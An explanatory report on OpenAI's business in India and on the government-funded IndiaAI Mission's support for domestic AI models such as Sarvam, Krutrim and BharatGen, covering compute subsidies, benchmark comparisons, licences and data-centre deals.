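# OpenAI in India and India's own AI models: Sarvam, Krutrim and BharatGen

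## How India came to fund its own models, 2023 to 2025

India is one of the largest markets of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that it had 100 million weekly users there, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, an Indian government programme called the IndiaAI Mission pays Indian companies and institutes to build their own AI models.

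The Mission funds foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can use to build many applications. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes them for anyone to download. Running a model to answer requests is called "inference". Training and inference both need specialised chips, usually GPUs, and the industry measures their use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

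Indian officials and founders often say they want "sovereign AI", which can mean control over stored data, the running of the model, the model's weights or the chips. Data residency guarantees that customers' data is stored in India, but the model can run elsewhere. A chatbot can keep its records in Mumbai and still send every question to a data centre in Virginia. With local inference, the model runs on computers in India, but a foreign owner can still raise the price or withdraw the service. An Indian organisation that holds the weights avoids that risk, whether it trained the model or downloaded an open-weight one from abroad. It still needs chips, so it depends on the companies that design them and on the export rules of those companies' governments.

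Speakers rarely specify which of these they mean. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, called for investment in domestic models, computing and talent in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026). He added talent to the list but left out who makes the chips.

### Altman in Delhi, 2023 and 2025

The argument over whether India should build foundation models at all began when Altman spoke at an Economic Times event in India on 7 June 2023, which Mollman (2023) covered for Fortune. According to Analytics Drift's transcript, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked Altman whether there were "spaces where you see an Indian startup building foundational AI models". He then asked more specifically where a team with "three super-smart engineers, having not 100, but USD 10 million each" could build "something truly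 substantial".

DailyAI quoted Altman as answering, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." He added that Indians "shouldn't try", that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things. DailyAI left out the engineers and the money when it quoted Anandan's question, so Altman's answer seems to be about the whole country.

Indian executives took it that way. C.P. Gurnani, then chief executive of the IT services company Tech Mahindra, replied on Twitter, "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". In a tweet that Pradhan reproduced, Altman protested that the quotation was "really taken out of context". He wrote that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, which he still thought would not work. He added that he had also told Indians to try, and that he thought it was the "wrong question".

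On the same visit, Altman supported public funding for AI. "Some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea," he said, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023), and he named health care as a government service that AI could improve. So his pessimism was about a thinly funded start-up competing directly with OpenAI. Years later, Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* still reduced the visit to Altman telling India not to aspire to foundation models.

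Altman returned to India on 5 February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January, and its low reported cost had made people question what a capable model requires. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* noted that India opened its call for model proposals on 30 January. Sitting beside the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, Altman said his earlier comment belonged to "a very specific time", though he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, Storyboard18 reported. He was more hopeful about models below the frontier, saying they were "still not cheap" but "doable", according to LatestLY's *Sam Altman India Visit*.

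Altman also said, "I think India should be doing everything." The Reuters report in New India Abroad called this a reversal, but it was only a partial one, because his view of frontier costs had not changed. He also had a commercial reason to be encouraging, since India had become OpenAI's second-largest market by users, and the number of users there had tripled in a year. Vaishnaw announced that Altman was willing to collaborate on GPUs, models and apps but, as Mathrubhumi noted, gave no further details.

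### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The Indian cabinet had approved the Mission on 7 March 2024. The Prime Minister's Office listed the "tech sovereignty of India" among the Mission's aims. The budget is ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so the total is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. IndiaAI, a unit under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs the programme.

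The Mission has seven "pillars", which Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2024) described the day after the approval. One subsidises computing, and another, the innovation centre, supports foundation models. The other five cover a shared platform for datasets, applications for public needs, training in AI skills, finance for start-ups, and safe and trusted AI.

Computing takes the largest share, and the government gets it by pooling companies' GPUs. In August 2024 the ministry invited cloud and data-centre firms to join a list of approved suppliers. Nineteen bid and ten passed the technical review. The lowest bidder for each type of chip joins first, and the others may join if they match its price, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Start-ups, universities, small firms and public bodies can book time on the chips,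 and the Mission pays up to 40 per cent of the cost.

The lowest bid for a six-month booking of a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, was ₹139 an hour, against a market price that the ministry put at ₹400.50. A 40 per cent subsidy reduces the user's share to about ₹83. Some other chips cost much less, so the figure of about ₹65 an hour that officials and commentators usually give is best read as a rough average. Some of the ministry's advertised discounts are overstated. It claimed 88 per cent off the hourly price of an eight-chip H100 machine, but it assumed a market price of ₹11,208, nearly three times what eight single H100s would cost at the ministry's own market rate. Compared with the price of eight single chips, the discount is about 65 per cent.

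At ₹65, a training run on 1,000 GPUs for 90 days works out as follows:

1,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 2.16 million GPU-hours

2.16 million × ₹65 = ₹140.4 million, or about ₹14 crore

That is around $1.6 million at 2025 exchange rates, well within the budget Anandan had described. It excludes salaries, data and failed runs, and the amount of computing is modest by the standards of the leading laboratories. On H100s booked by the month at the ministry's stated market price of ₹450, the same run would cost about ₹97 crore.

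The pool grew from 18,417 GPUs after the first round of bids to 34,333 by 30 May 2025, when seven bidders made offers in a second round, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). By December 2025 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, counted 38,000, against an original target of 10,000. But in mid-2025 suppliers had installed just over 17,000 of the GPUs they had promised, and two of the first ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had yet to deploy theirs, as Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported. Every chip type in both rounds came from one of four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Intel or Amazon.

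In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist and columnist Sahdev (2026) objects to the emphasis on computing. He puts computing at over 40 per cent of the Mission's allocation, citing an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Sahdev argues that the price of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year without Indian help, while India's smaller languages can no longer be recorded once their last speakers die. He would therefore spend the next rupee on data. His point about languages is strong, but his point about prices is weaker because a team that wants to train a model now has to pay today's price, and he concedes that a start-up without GPUs cannot begin. He also notes that the Mission used only about ₹800 crore of a ₹2,000 crore annual budget, which suggests that a shortage of money did not hold back the work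 on data.

### Choosing the builders

The call for proposals opened on 30 January 2025 to start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs. Proposals were due by the 15th of each month, and IndiaAI promised to review them within a month, hear presentations from shortlisted applicants, and then sign a funding or investment agreement. Reviewers judged the team, the technical approach, the timetable, the intended uses, legal and ethical compliance, the potential to scale, and the finances. Models had to be trained on Indian datasets. An official told applicants they could build on an existing open-source model if they convinced the experts, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

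By 30 April 2025 the ministry had 506 proposals. It chose twelve builders in three rounds, the last of which Sharma (2025), in *8 more companies added to India AI mission*, reported:

| Date in 2025 | Builders chosen |
|---|---|
| 26 April | Sarvam AI |
| 30 May | Soket AI, Gnani AI, Gan AI |
| 18 September | BharatGen (a consortium led by IIT Bombay), Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra, Avataar AI, Zeinteiq Aitech Innovations, Genloop Intelligence, NeuroDX (Intellihealth), Shodh AI |

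Of the May winners, Soket was to build a general model with 120 billion parameters, Gnani a voice model with 14 billion, and Gan a multilingual text-to-speech model with 70 billion. Vaishnaw asked each company to reach the world's top five in its field. Tech Mahindra, whose chief executive had accepted Altman's challenge in 2023, received government support in September.

Sources conflict on how much of these builders' computing the state pays for. An unnamed source told Outlook Business for *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* that they get it free, while other users get the 40 per cent subsidy. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau wrote that the support covers up to 25 per cent of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity. The largest early award, to Sarvam, matches neither account. Sarvam received ₹98.68 crore towards the use of 4,096 H100s for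 six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. At the lowest bid of ₹139 per GPU-hour, that much computing costs about ₹246 crore, so Sarvam seems to have received the ordinary 40 per cent subsidy.

In return, the state can use the funded models for public purposes and may take shares in the companies. *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table* (Das, 2025) reported, citing founders of three shortlisted start-ups, that the ministry was considering stakes of 2 to 4 per cent. By 2026, according to Free Press Journal, the state was expected to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in exchange for computing support rather than cash. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of about $1.5 billion. Sarvam promised to publish its model's weights only after the entrepreneur Paras Chopra and others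 asked why a model built with taxpayers' money should stay closed.

### Krutrim, outside the Mission

Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the ride-hailing company Ola and the electric-vehicle maker Ola Electric, announced Krutrim in late 2023, before the Mission existed. It was the best-known private response to Altman. Aggarwal planned to compete with OpenAI in models, Nvidia in chips and Microsoft in data centres at once. On a podcast he paraphrased Altman's message in Hindi as "Tumse na ho payega" ("you won't be able to do it"), and said he hoped to say the same one day in the Bay Area. In January 2024 Krutrim raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, making it India's first AI "unicorn", a start-up worth at least that much.

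Krutrim never received model funding from the IndiaAI Mission. It is not among the twelve builders, and the government still counted twelve models in February 2026. It was also not among the GPU suppliers in the bidding rounds of January and May 2025. Its money came from investors, Aggarwal and debt. In early 2025 Aggarwal committed ₹2,000 crore, reportedly from his family office, and promised that Krutrim would raise ₹10,000 crore within the year. Outlook Business reported that Krutrim did not raise the larger sum in that time. Aggarwal also pledged part of his Ola Electric stake to secure loans.

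Krutrim trained its first model from scratch on Indian data, and the model understood about 22 Indian languages and could write in ten, according to *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026). A successor, Krutrim-2, had 12 billion parameters, according to Envisioning's *Krutrim AI Foundation Models*. In June 2025 the company launched Kruti, an assistant for tasks such as booking cabs and ordering food.

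Few people used Krutrim's products. Outlook Business found that Kruti had just over 100,000 downloads on Google's app store by mid-December 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 110 million Indian users. Downloads and users are different measures, but that can't explain a thousandfold gap. Krutrim's open models were downloaded about a thousand times a month, while popular ones were downloaded millions of times. Former employees blamed Aggarwal's impatience. They said he moved teams from training models to imitating the search start-up Perplexity, and that one executive left after hearing that the cloud unit should match Amazon's in six months. Most of these critics spoke anonymously, and Ola declined to comment, but about a dozen senior people did leave, as did much of the chip team.

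Krutrim laid off more than 100 people in July 2025, mostly from a linguistics team of nearly 600, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees*. It cut another 50 in September, including specialists in Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi, bringing the year's total to more than 200. Late that year the company paused chip design. It did not appear in any session of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and it withdrew Kruti from app stores in April, AIChief reported.

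In May 2026 Krutrim presented itself as a provider of cloud computing for AI. It announced revenue of about ₹300 crore for the financial year to March, three times the previous year's, and its first annual profit, according to Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026). HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026) reported that the company cut another 20 to 25 product and engineering jobs two months later. The profit is weak evidence of outside demand. A few months before the announcement, Outlook Business had found that the cloud business had no significant external customers and that much of Krutrim's revenue came from other Ola companies. The May figures did not separate revenue from outside customers and revenue from Ola companies. Krutrim also described its cloud as free of "external dependencies", but it has to run that cloud on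 other companies' chips because its own chip design is on hold.

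## What Sarvam, BharatGen and others built with public support

### Sarvam-M

Sarvam released Sarvam-M on 23 May 2025, four weeks after the IndiaAI Mission chose the company as its first builder. The model has 24 billion parameters and works in Indian languages. Sarvam built it by adapting Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, rather than training one from scratch, as Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* explained.

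Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes two stages of extra training. The model first learned from example answers. Engineers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Sarvam AI's *sarvamM* (2025), an entry in the government's model repository, reports that this improved on Mistral Small by an average of 20 per cent on Indian-language tests and 21.6 per cent on mathematics.

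The release still drew criticism. A week later, Agarwal (2025), in *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate*, asked whether the company deserved its investors' money and its official role. Others pointed out that only a few hundred people had downloaded the model, but that soon changed. DeepakNess (2025), in *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM*, recorded 269,186 downloads by 4 June, though automated systems can inflate such counts. The model's French origin mattered more, because adapting Mistral's model did not show that an Indian team could train a large one from scratch, which was the job the Mission had given Sarvam.

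### Sarvam 30B and 105B

Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It trained both from scratch and then published the weights.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses all its parameters to process each token. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes a "mixture of experts" design instead, in which most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The 30B model uses about 2.4 billion parameters per token, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. The larger model uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Each model therefore needs less than a tenth of the computation that an ordinary model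 of its size would need, but the computer still has to keep all the parameters in memory.

Sarvam trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. The text included web pages, code, mathematics and a good deal of synthetic data (text generated by AI models). Sarvam wrote that the ten most-spoken Indian languages received a substantial part of the training budget, but gave no percentage. During reinforcement learning, the engineers concentrated on problems that the model solved some of the time, since it learns little from problems it always or never solves.

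The company also built its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenisers designed mainly for English tend to break Indian scripts into many small fragments. The average number of tokens per word is called "fertility". Reducing it from four to two in Odia would cut a 500-word answer from 2,000 tokens to 1,000. Because the model produces tokens one at a time, the answer would cost about half as much and arrive in about half the time. Sarvam's tokeniser covers all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution, in 12 scripts. The company reported the largest savings over other open tokenisers in less-resourced languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

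Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reported that all the training took place in India, on Mission-subsidised chips supplied by the data-centre company Yotta. The chips came from Nvidia, which also provided software for training and running the models. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including foreign companies, use and change the models and sell products based on them.

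### BharatGen's Param models

BharatGen, the academic consortium led by IIT Bombay, has two public funders, the Department of Science and Technology and the IndiaAI Mission. In *Launch of BharatGen*, the Department asked the consortium to build models that can learn from little data, because many Indian languages have little text online. Sify put the IndiaAI Mission's contribution at nearly ₹900 crore, almost 9 per cent of the Mission's budget, and called BharatGen its biggest beneficiary.

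The consortium's first model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and worked in English and Hindi. BharatGen later adapted it for farming and finance, and also released speech recognition and text-to-speech models for 12 languages. Its largest published text model, Param2, has 17 billion parameters, uses 2.4 billion of them for each token, and covers English and 22 Indian languages. BharatGen's *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking* documents the model in more detail than Sarvam has given for its own models. Two of Param2's experts process every token, to hold knowledge that the languages share, and a router chooses six more for each token. Param2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Sarvam's larger model.

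BharatGen trained Param2 on 22.1 trillion tokens. In its published breakdown, it classified about 11 trillion as English, 4.3 trillion as code, and about 3.5 trillion, or 16 per cent, as Hindi and other Indian languages. The Mission requires builders to train on Indian datasets, but a model can evidently meet that condition while training on far more English than Indian-language text.

The model card gives the computing as "576 GPU hours", which cannot be right. That is just the number of hours in the 24 days that training took. The card's energy estimate makes it possible to work out the real figure. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and BharatGen added 25 per cent for cooling and other overheads, which makes 0.875 kilowatts per chip:

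258,048 kilowatt-hours ÷ 0.875 = 294,912 GPU-hours

294,912 GPU-hours ÷ 576 hours = 512 GPUs

At the Mission's lowest bid of ₹139 an hour, that run would cost about ₹4 crore before any subsidy. That is less than 1% of the ₹900 crore, so most of the money must be for salaries, other work or larger future models.

Param2's licence is stricter than Sarvam's. *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), BharatGen's entry in the government's repository, lists a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. An Indian start-up therefore needs separate permission to sell a product based on this publicly funded model.

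The other builders have published less. ANI reported in July 2026 that Vaishnaw had told Parliament that month about a speech-to-speech model from Gnani. According to ANI (2026), *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, the Mission's list has grown from 12 builders to 20 model proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones.

### How they compare with OpenAI's models

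Sarvam published a comparison of its 105B model with two OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model of similar size, and o4-mini is a small closed one. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
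| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

Sarvam wrote that its 105B model matches or beats most models of its class. By the company's own figures, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on eight of the 13 tests reported for both models, usually by a small margin. Sarvam 105B did much better than o4-mini at finding information on the web, scoring 49.5 per cent on BrowseComp against 28.3. That is a respectable result for a first attempt at this size. But OpenAI had newer and stronger models by then, and Sarvam acknowledged that it was comparing its model with the previous generation. Its reporting is also careless in places, with the 30B model's AIME score given as 88.3 per cent in the text and 80.0 in the table.

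In independent tests by the company Artificial Analysis in April 2026, the 105B model scored 18 and the 30B model scored 12 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from a Mistral model, had scored 8, so the company did better with models it built itself. By August, Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) had concluded that Indian AI was also the weakest on the market. It counted 257 models on sale worldwide, two of them from India.

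BharatGen compared Param2 with GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. Param2 scored higher on a Hindi version of MMLU, a general knowledge test (59.2 to 50.3), and on HumanEval, a programming test (36.6 to 24.4). It scored lower on Sanskriti, a test of knowledge about Indian culture (66.5 to 75.1). However, BharatGen switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model, and GPT-OSS-20B relies heavily on it. Sarvam's table lists GPT-OSS-20B at 95.7 on HumanEval, almost four times BharatGen's figure. Param2's higher scores are therefore weak evidence of how the two models compare in normal use.

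Around the February summit, the government said that two Sarvam models had outperformed ChatGPT and Gemini on key benchmarks, according to The Tribune's *Govt to showcase homegrown Sarvam AI tool at global summit*. The models, neither of which is a general chatbot, were Sarvam Vision, which reads documents, and Bulbul V3, which turns text into speech. Vaishnaw wrote that "even the most critical reviewers" were praising Sarvam's work, as IANS's *India’s sovereign AI model strategy delivering results* reported.

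The claim rested on Sarvam's own results. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar reported that Sarvam Vision scored 84.3 per cent on olmOCR-Bench, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 93.28 per cent on OmniDocBench. IANS's *India's Sarvam AI outperforms global peers in OCR, speech models* presented these scores as achievements in Indian languages, but both came from the English-only parts of the tests. News Arena India (2026) answered "yes and no" to the question of whether Sarvam had beaten its rivals. On the published evidence, Sarvam had a strong document reader, but the government had no grounds for suggesting that Indian models were generally better than OpenAI's.

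### Tests in Indian languages

Sarvam reported its best results in Indian languages, where it might be expected to lead. It wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into the 22 scheduled languages, using both the native script and the Latin letters people often use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of these comparisons on average, and the 30B model won 89 per cent.

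Those figures probably overstate Sarvam's performance. The company designed the test, and two of the four criteria reward fluency and the right script, which its training emphasised. The translated prompts also miss many questions that people in Tamil Nadu, for example, would ask but an English speaker would not. The reference answers for judging usefulness came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, one of two American models that Sarvam used to measure its independence from such models.

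OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a different approach. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, linguists and artists, who wrote 2,278 questions directly in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten subjects, such as food, law and religion. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. An AI model checks the answer against the list. If the items are worth five, three and two points and an answer satisfies the first and last, it scores 70 per cent.

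OpenAI then tested the questions on its strongest models of the time, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes scores low by design and puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors. The questions also differ between languages, so a model that scores higher in Tamil than in Odia is not necessarily better at Tamil. OpenAI concluded that its models had improved significantly over the previous couple of years and still had "substantial room for improvement". Sarvam did not include IndQA in its benchmark tables, and an IndQA score would be better evidence than Sarvam's own test.

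### Safety testing

Sarvam's release post describes its safety training but gives no safety test results. Its engineers assembled examples of general and India-specific risks, used automated attacks to find prompts that produced unsafe replies, and trained the models on safe replies to those prompts. Without test results, outsiders cannot know how often the finished models still give harmful answers, or whether they are as safe in Santali as in English.

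BharatGen is more candid, listing "No Guardrails" among Param2's limitations and warning that the model may produce biased, false or harmful text. It tells organisations to evaluate the model's safety themselves before deploying it. The card for an earlier model, *Param 1-2.9B-Instruct*, likewise describes it as an early version. This approach is reasonable for a research release, but it leaves the most expensive part of the work to hospitals, schools or government departments that may not know how to do it.

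### Who gets the computing

A large part of the Mission's support has gone to a few builders. Outlook Business put the GPU subsidies paid by mid-2025 at about ₹111.85 crore. If that total included Sarvam's award of ₹98.68 crore, Sarvam had received 88 per cent of the money.

By August 2026 the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI. Sarvam's 4,096 chips for six months come to nearly 18 million GPU-hours, almost twice that total, so the official figure apparently excludes them. Students and researchers are a small group even among the other users. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told Parliament in March 2026 that they accounted for 36 of the 190 projects approved by then, compared with 78 for government bodies.

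The best argument for concentrating computing power in a few projects is that training a large model takes a lot of it. If the Mission had divided Sarvam's allocation equally among 237 projects, each would have received about 75,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of what BharatGen needed for Param2. The projects could have run experiments, but none could have trained a large model.

But this does not justify an award as large as Sarvam's. The computing needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, the main training of Sarvam's two models took about three times as much computing as Param2, or around 900,000 GPU-hours, which is 5 per cent of the allocation. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning also use a lot of computing, and Sarvam may be saving some of the allocation for the "significantly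 larger" models it says it will train next. The company has not published how much computing it used, and it should, because the public paid for part of it.

The large awards also left chips available for smaller users. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) found in February that the Mission's portal had just over 300 users, and that only 15,114 of around 40,000 GPUs were in use. It suggested that bureaucratic hurdles were keeping people away. If so, faster approvals would help researchers more than reducing Sarvam's share or adding the 25,000 GPUs that the ministry was planning.

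Other critics say the Mission is buying the wrong things. Sahdev would prioritize data over chips, and adds that GPUs lose their value within a few years. The suppliers who own the chips bear that loss directly, though they presumably pass it on in their prices. Param2 supports his case better, because so little of its training text was in Indian languages. The government runs a data repository, AIKosh, which held 7,541 datasets by February 2026 according to the Press Information Bureau, but that number doesn't show how much usable text there is in Bodo or Dogri.

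An opinion article in Rising Kashmir argues that cheap access to Nvidia chips will make it harder for India to produce its own GPU by 2029. Sarvam and BharatGen both used Nvidia's software to train their models and would have to adapt that work to move to an Indian chip. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object to choosing champions at all. They wrote in November 2026, after Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, some of them Chinese. They think Sarvam's decision reflects a policy that supports selected companies without building the industry around them.

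### Sarvam's investors and the state's stake

Private investors have concentrated their money even more than the government has. According to the data company Tracxn, start-ups building AI for Indian languages raised $399 million from January to late October 2026, and Sarvam took 87 per cent of it, leaving little more than $50 million for all the others. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) put Sarvam's total at $346 million, while Das (2026), in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*, put it at $345 million. The difference looks like rounding.

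Earlier reports of $300 million covered a single Sarvam funding round, while Tracxn counted everything the company raised in the year. The other $45 million could have come from a later addition to the round or a separate investment.

The government is expected to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam through convertible instruments, which turn into shares later, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At that funding round's valuation, the shares would be worth more than the roughly $11 million in computing that the state contributed. The public would share in Sarvam's success, but a stake that small would not by itself let the government block a sale of the company or decide which models it builds.

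## OpenAI's offer to be a partner, 2025 to November 2026

### A training agreement, an office and a cheap subscription

While Sarvam and BharatGen trained their models, OpenAI was building a business in India. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia* (2025) announced that from 7 May 2025 the company would offer data residency in India to developers and to companies and universities that pay for ChatGPT. OpenAI guaranteed that their data would be stored in India, but not that inference would run there.

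That year OpenAI also partnered with the IndiaAI Mission to train people in AI skills. The partnership did not make OpenAI one of the Mission's model builders.

In August 2025 OpenAI announced its first Indian office, in New Delhi, according to Indian Startup News' *OpenAI plans to open new offices in Bengaluru and Mumbai* (2026). Its staff would deal with government bodies, businesses, developers and universities, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI to Open First India Office in Delhi by Year End* reported. Altman praised India's "strong government support through the IndiaAI Mission", though not any model the Mission had funded, and spoke of building AI for India and with India.

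OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, its budget subscription, in India before any other country, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). The plan cost ₹399 a month, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Go free annual subscription rolls out in India* (2025). For a limited time from 4 November 2025, OpenAI gave a free year, worth ₹4,788, to Indians who signed up and to existing subscribers. The earliest free years ran out in November 2026, so OpenAI is only now finding out how many of these users will pay.

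### OpenAI for India

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for India programme on 18 February 2026, at the Delhi summit where Sarvam presented its two large models (OpenAI, 2026). The company promised to "build sovereign AI capabilities" with Indian partners, beginning with the Tata Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates. Altman said the aim was to build AI "with India, for India, and in India".

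His earlier remarks about the Delhi office had not included the words "in India", which describe most of what OpenAI meant by "sovereign". As "sovereign AI infrastructure", it offered local data centres that would let customers meet rules on where data is stored and processed, but not Indian control of the model weights. A Hindustan Times analysis, reproduced in Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI wants to make India central to a $500 billion Stargate AI* (2026), also objected that a model can run locally and remain proprietary.

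The largest part of the programme is a data-centre deal with HyperVault, a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's IT company. OpenAI will be HyperVault's first customer, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and potentially growing to 1 gigawatt. India had about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity operating at the time, so the first phase would add about 6 per cent and the full gigawatt more than 60 per cent.

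The 100 megawatts can also be compared with the Mission's pool of 38,000 GPUs. BharatGen's energy estimate for Param2 implied 0.875 kilowatts per H100, including cooling:

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 0.875 = about 114,000 GPUs

That is three times as many chips as the Mission's pool has, for one customer. Newer chips draw more power, so the actual number would be lower, but each would also do more computation.

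Tata may not own those chips. In October 2025, four months before the OpenAI deal, TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said HyperVault planned to supply the "passive components" and that clients would bring their own computing and storage, according to Mint's *TCS announces monster AI pivot amid muted Q2 outing* (2025). Krithivasan put the cost at roughly $1 billion for every 150 megawatts. At that rate, OpenAI's first phase would cost about $670 million excluding chips, or half the Mission's five-year budget. If the same terms apply to OpenAI, an Indian company will own the buildings, power and cooling, and OpenAI will decide what runs in them.

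It is unclear whether any of this capacity is running yet. Neither company gave a site or a starting date in February. TCS's annual report describes OpenAI as an anchor customer for the first 100 megawatts, according to INDmoney's *TCS's ₹70,000 Crore AI Data Centre Bet*, which confirms demand but doesn't show that construction has started. In September, HyperVault announced that it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, to be built in phases, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) gives a target opening date of June 2028, but published dates vary. Unless HyperVault has another site ready, the 100 megawatts is still a plan.

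The two companies also described the staff deal differently. OpenAI wrote that over several years Tata would give employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, "starting with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees". A day later, TCS promised access for "several thousand" employees of the Tata Group. OpenAI may have been describing the eventual total and TCS the first batch, but only the smaller number looks like a near-term commitment. TCS will also use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and help sell OpenAI's products to its customers worldwide.

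OpenAI promised more than 100,000 licences for ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities. It named institutions including the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi and Manipal Academy of Higher Education. In its analysis, the Hindustan Times asked whether the licences would come with changes to teaching and reach public universities in smaller towns. Those are fair questions, because most of the named institutions are already selective or well funded. More broadly, the OpenAI Foundation and TCS plan to train young people in AI and aim to improve the livelihoods of at least one million of them.

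### A new head and two more offices

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Prabhjeet Singh, who had run Uber in India, as its managing director for the country. Singh is OpenAI's most senior leader there, responsible for consumer growth, business sales and partnerships, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Names Ex-Uber India Head Prabhjeet Singh As India MD* (2026).

In February, OpenAI said it would open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer of applications, told Business Standard that it had both by October. Raji said that twice as many Indians were using ChatGPT as a year earlier, and that OpenAI's products reached more than 1.2 billion people a week worldwide. The 100 million weekly users India had in February would be about a twelfth of that total, and India's share is presumably larger now.

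### Running a model inside India

Amazon provided an early way to run OpenAI's models entirely within India. On 18 August 2026 its cloud division, AWS, began offering GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna with a guarantee that requests would stay in the country, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Amazon moves requests between its Mumbai and Hyderabad data centres depending on demand. It left out the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither company publicly explained why, according to eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*.

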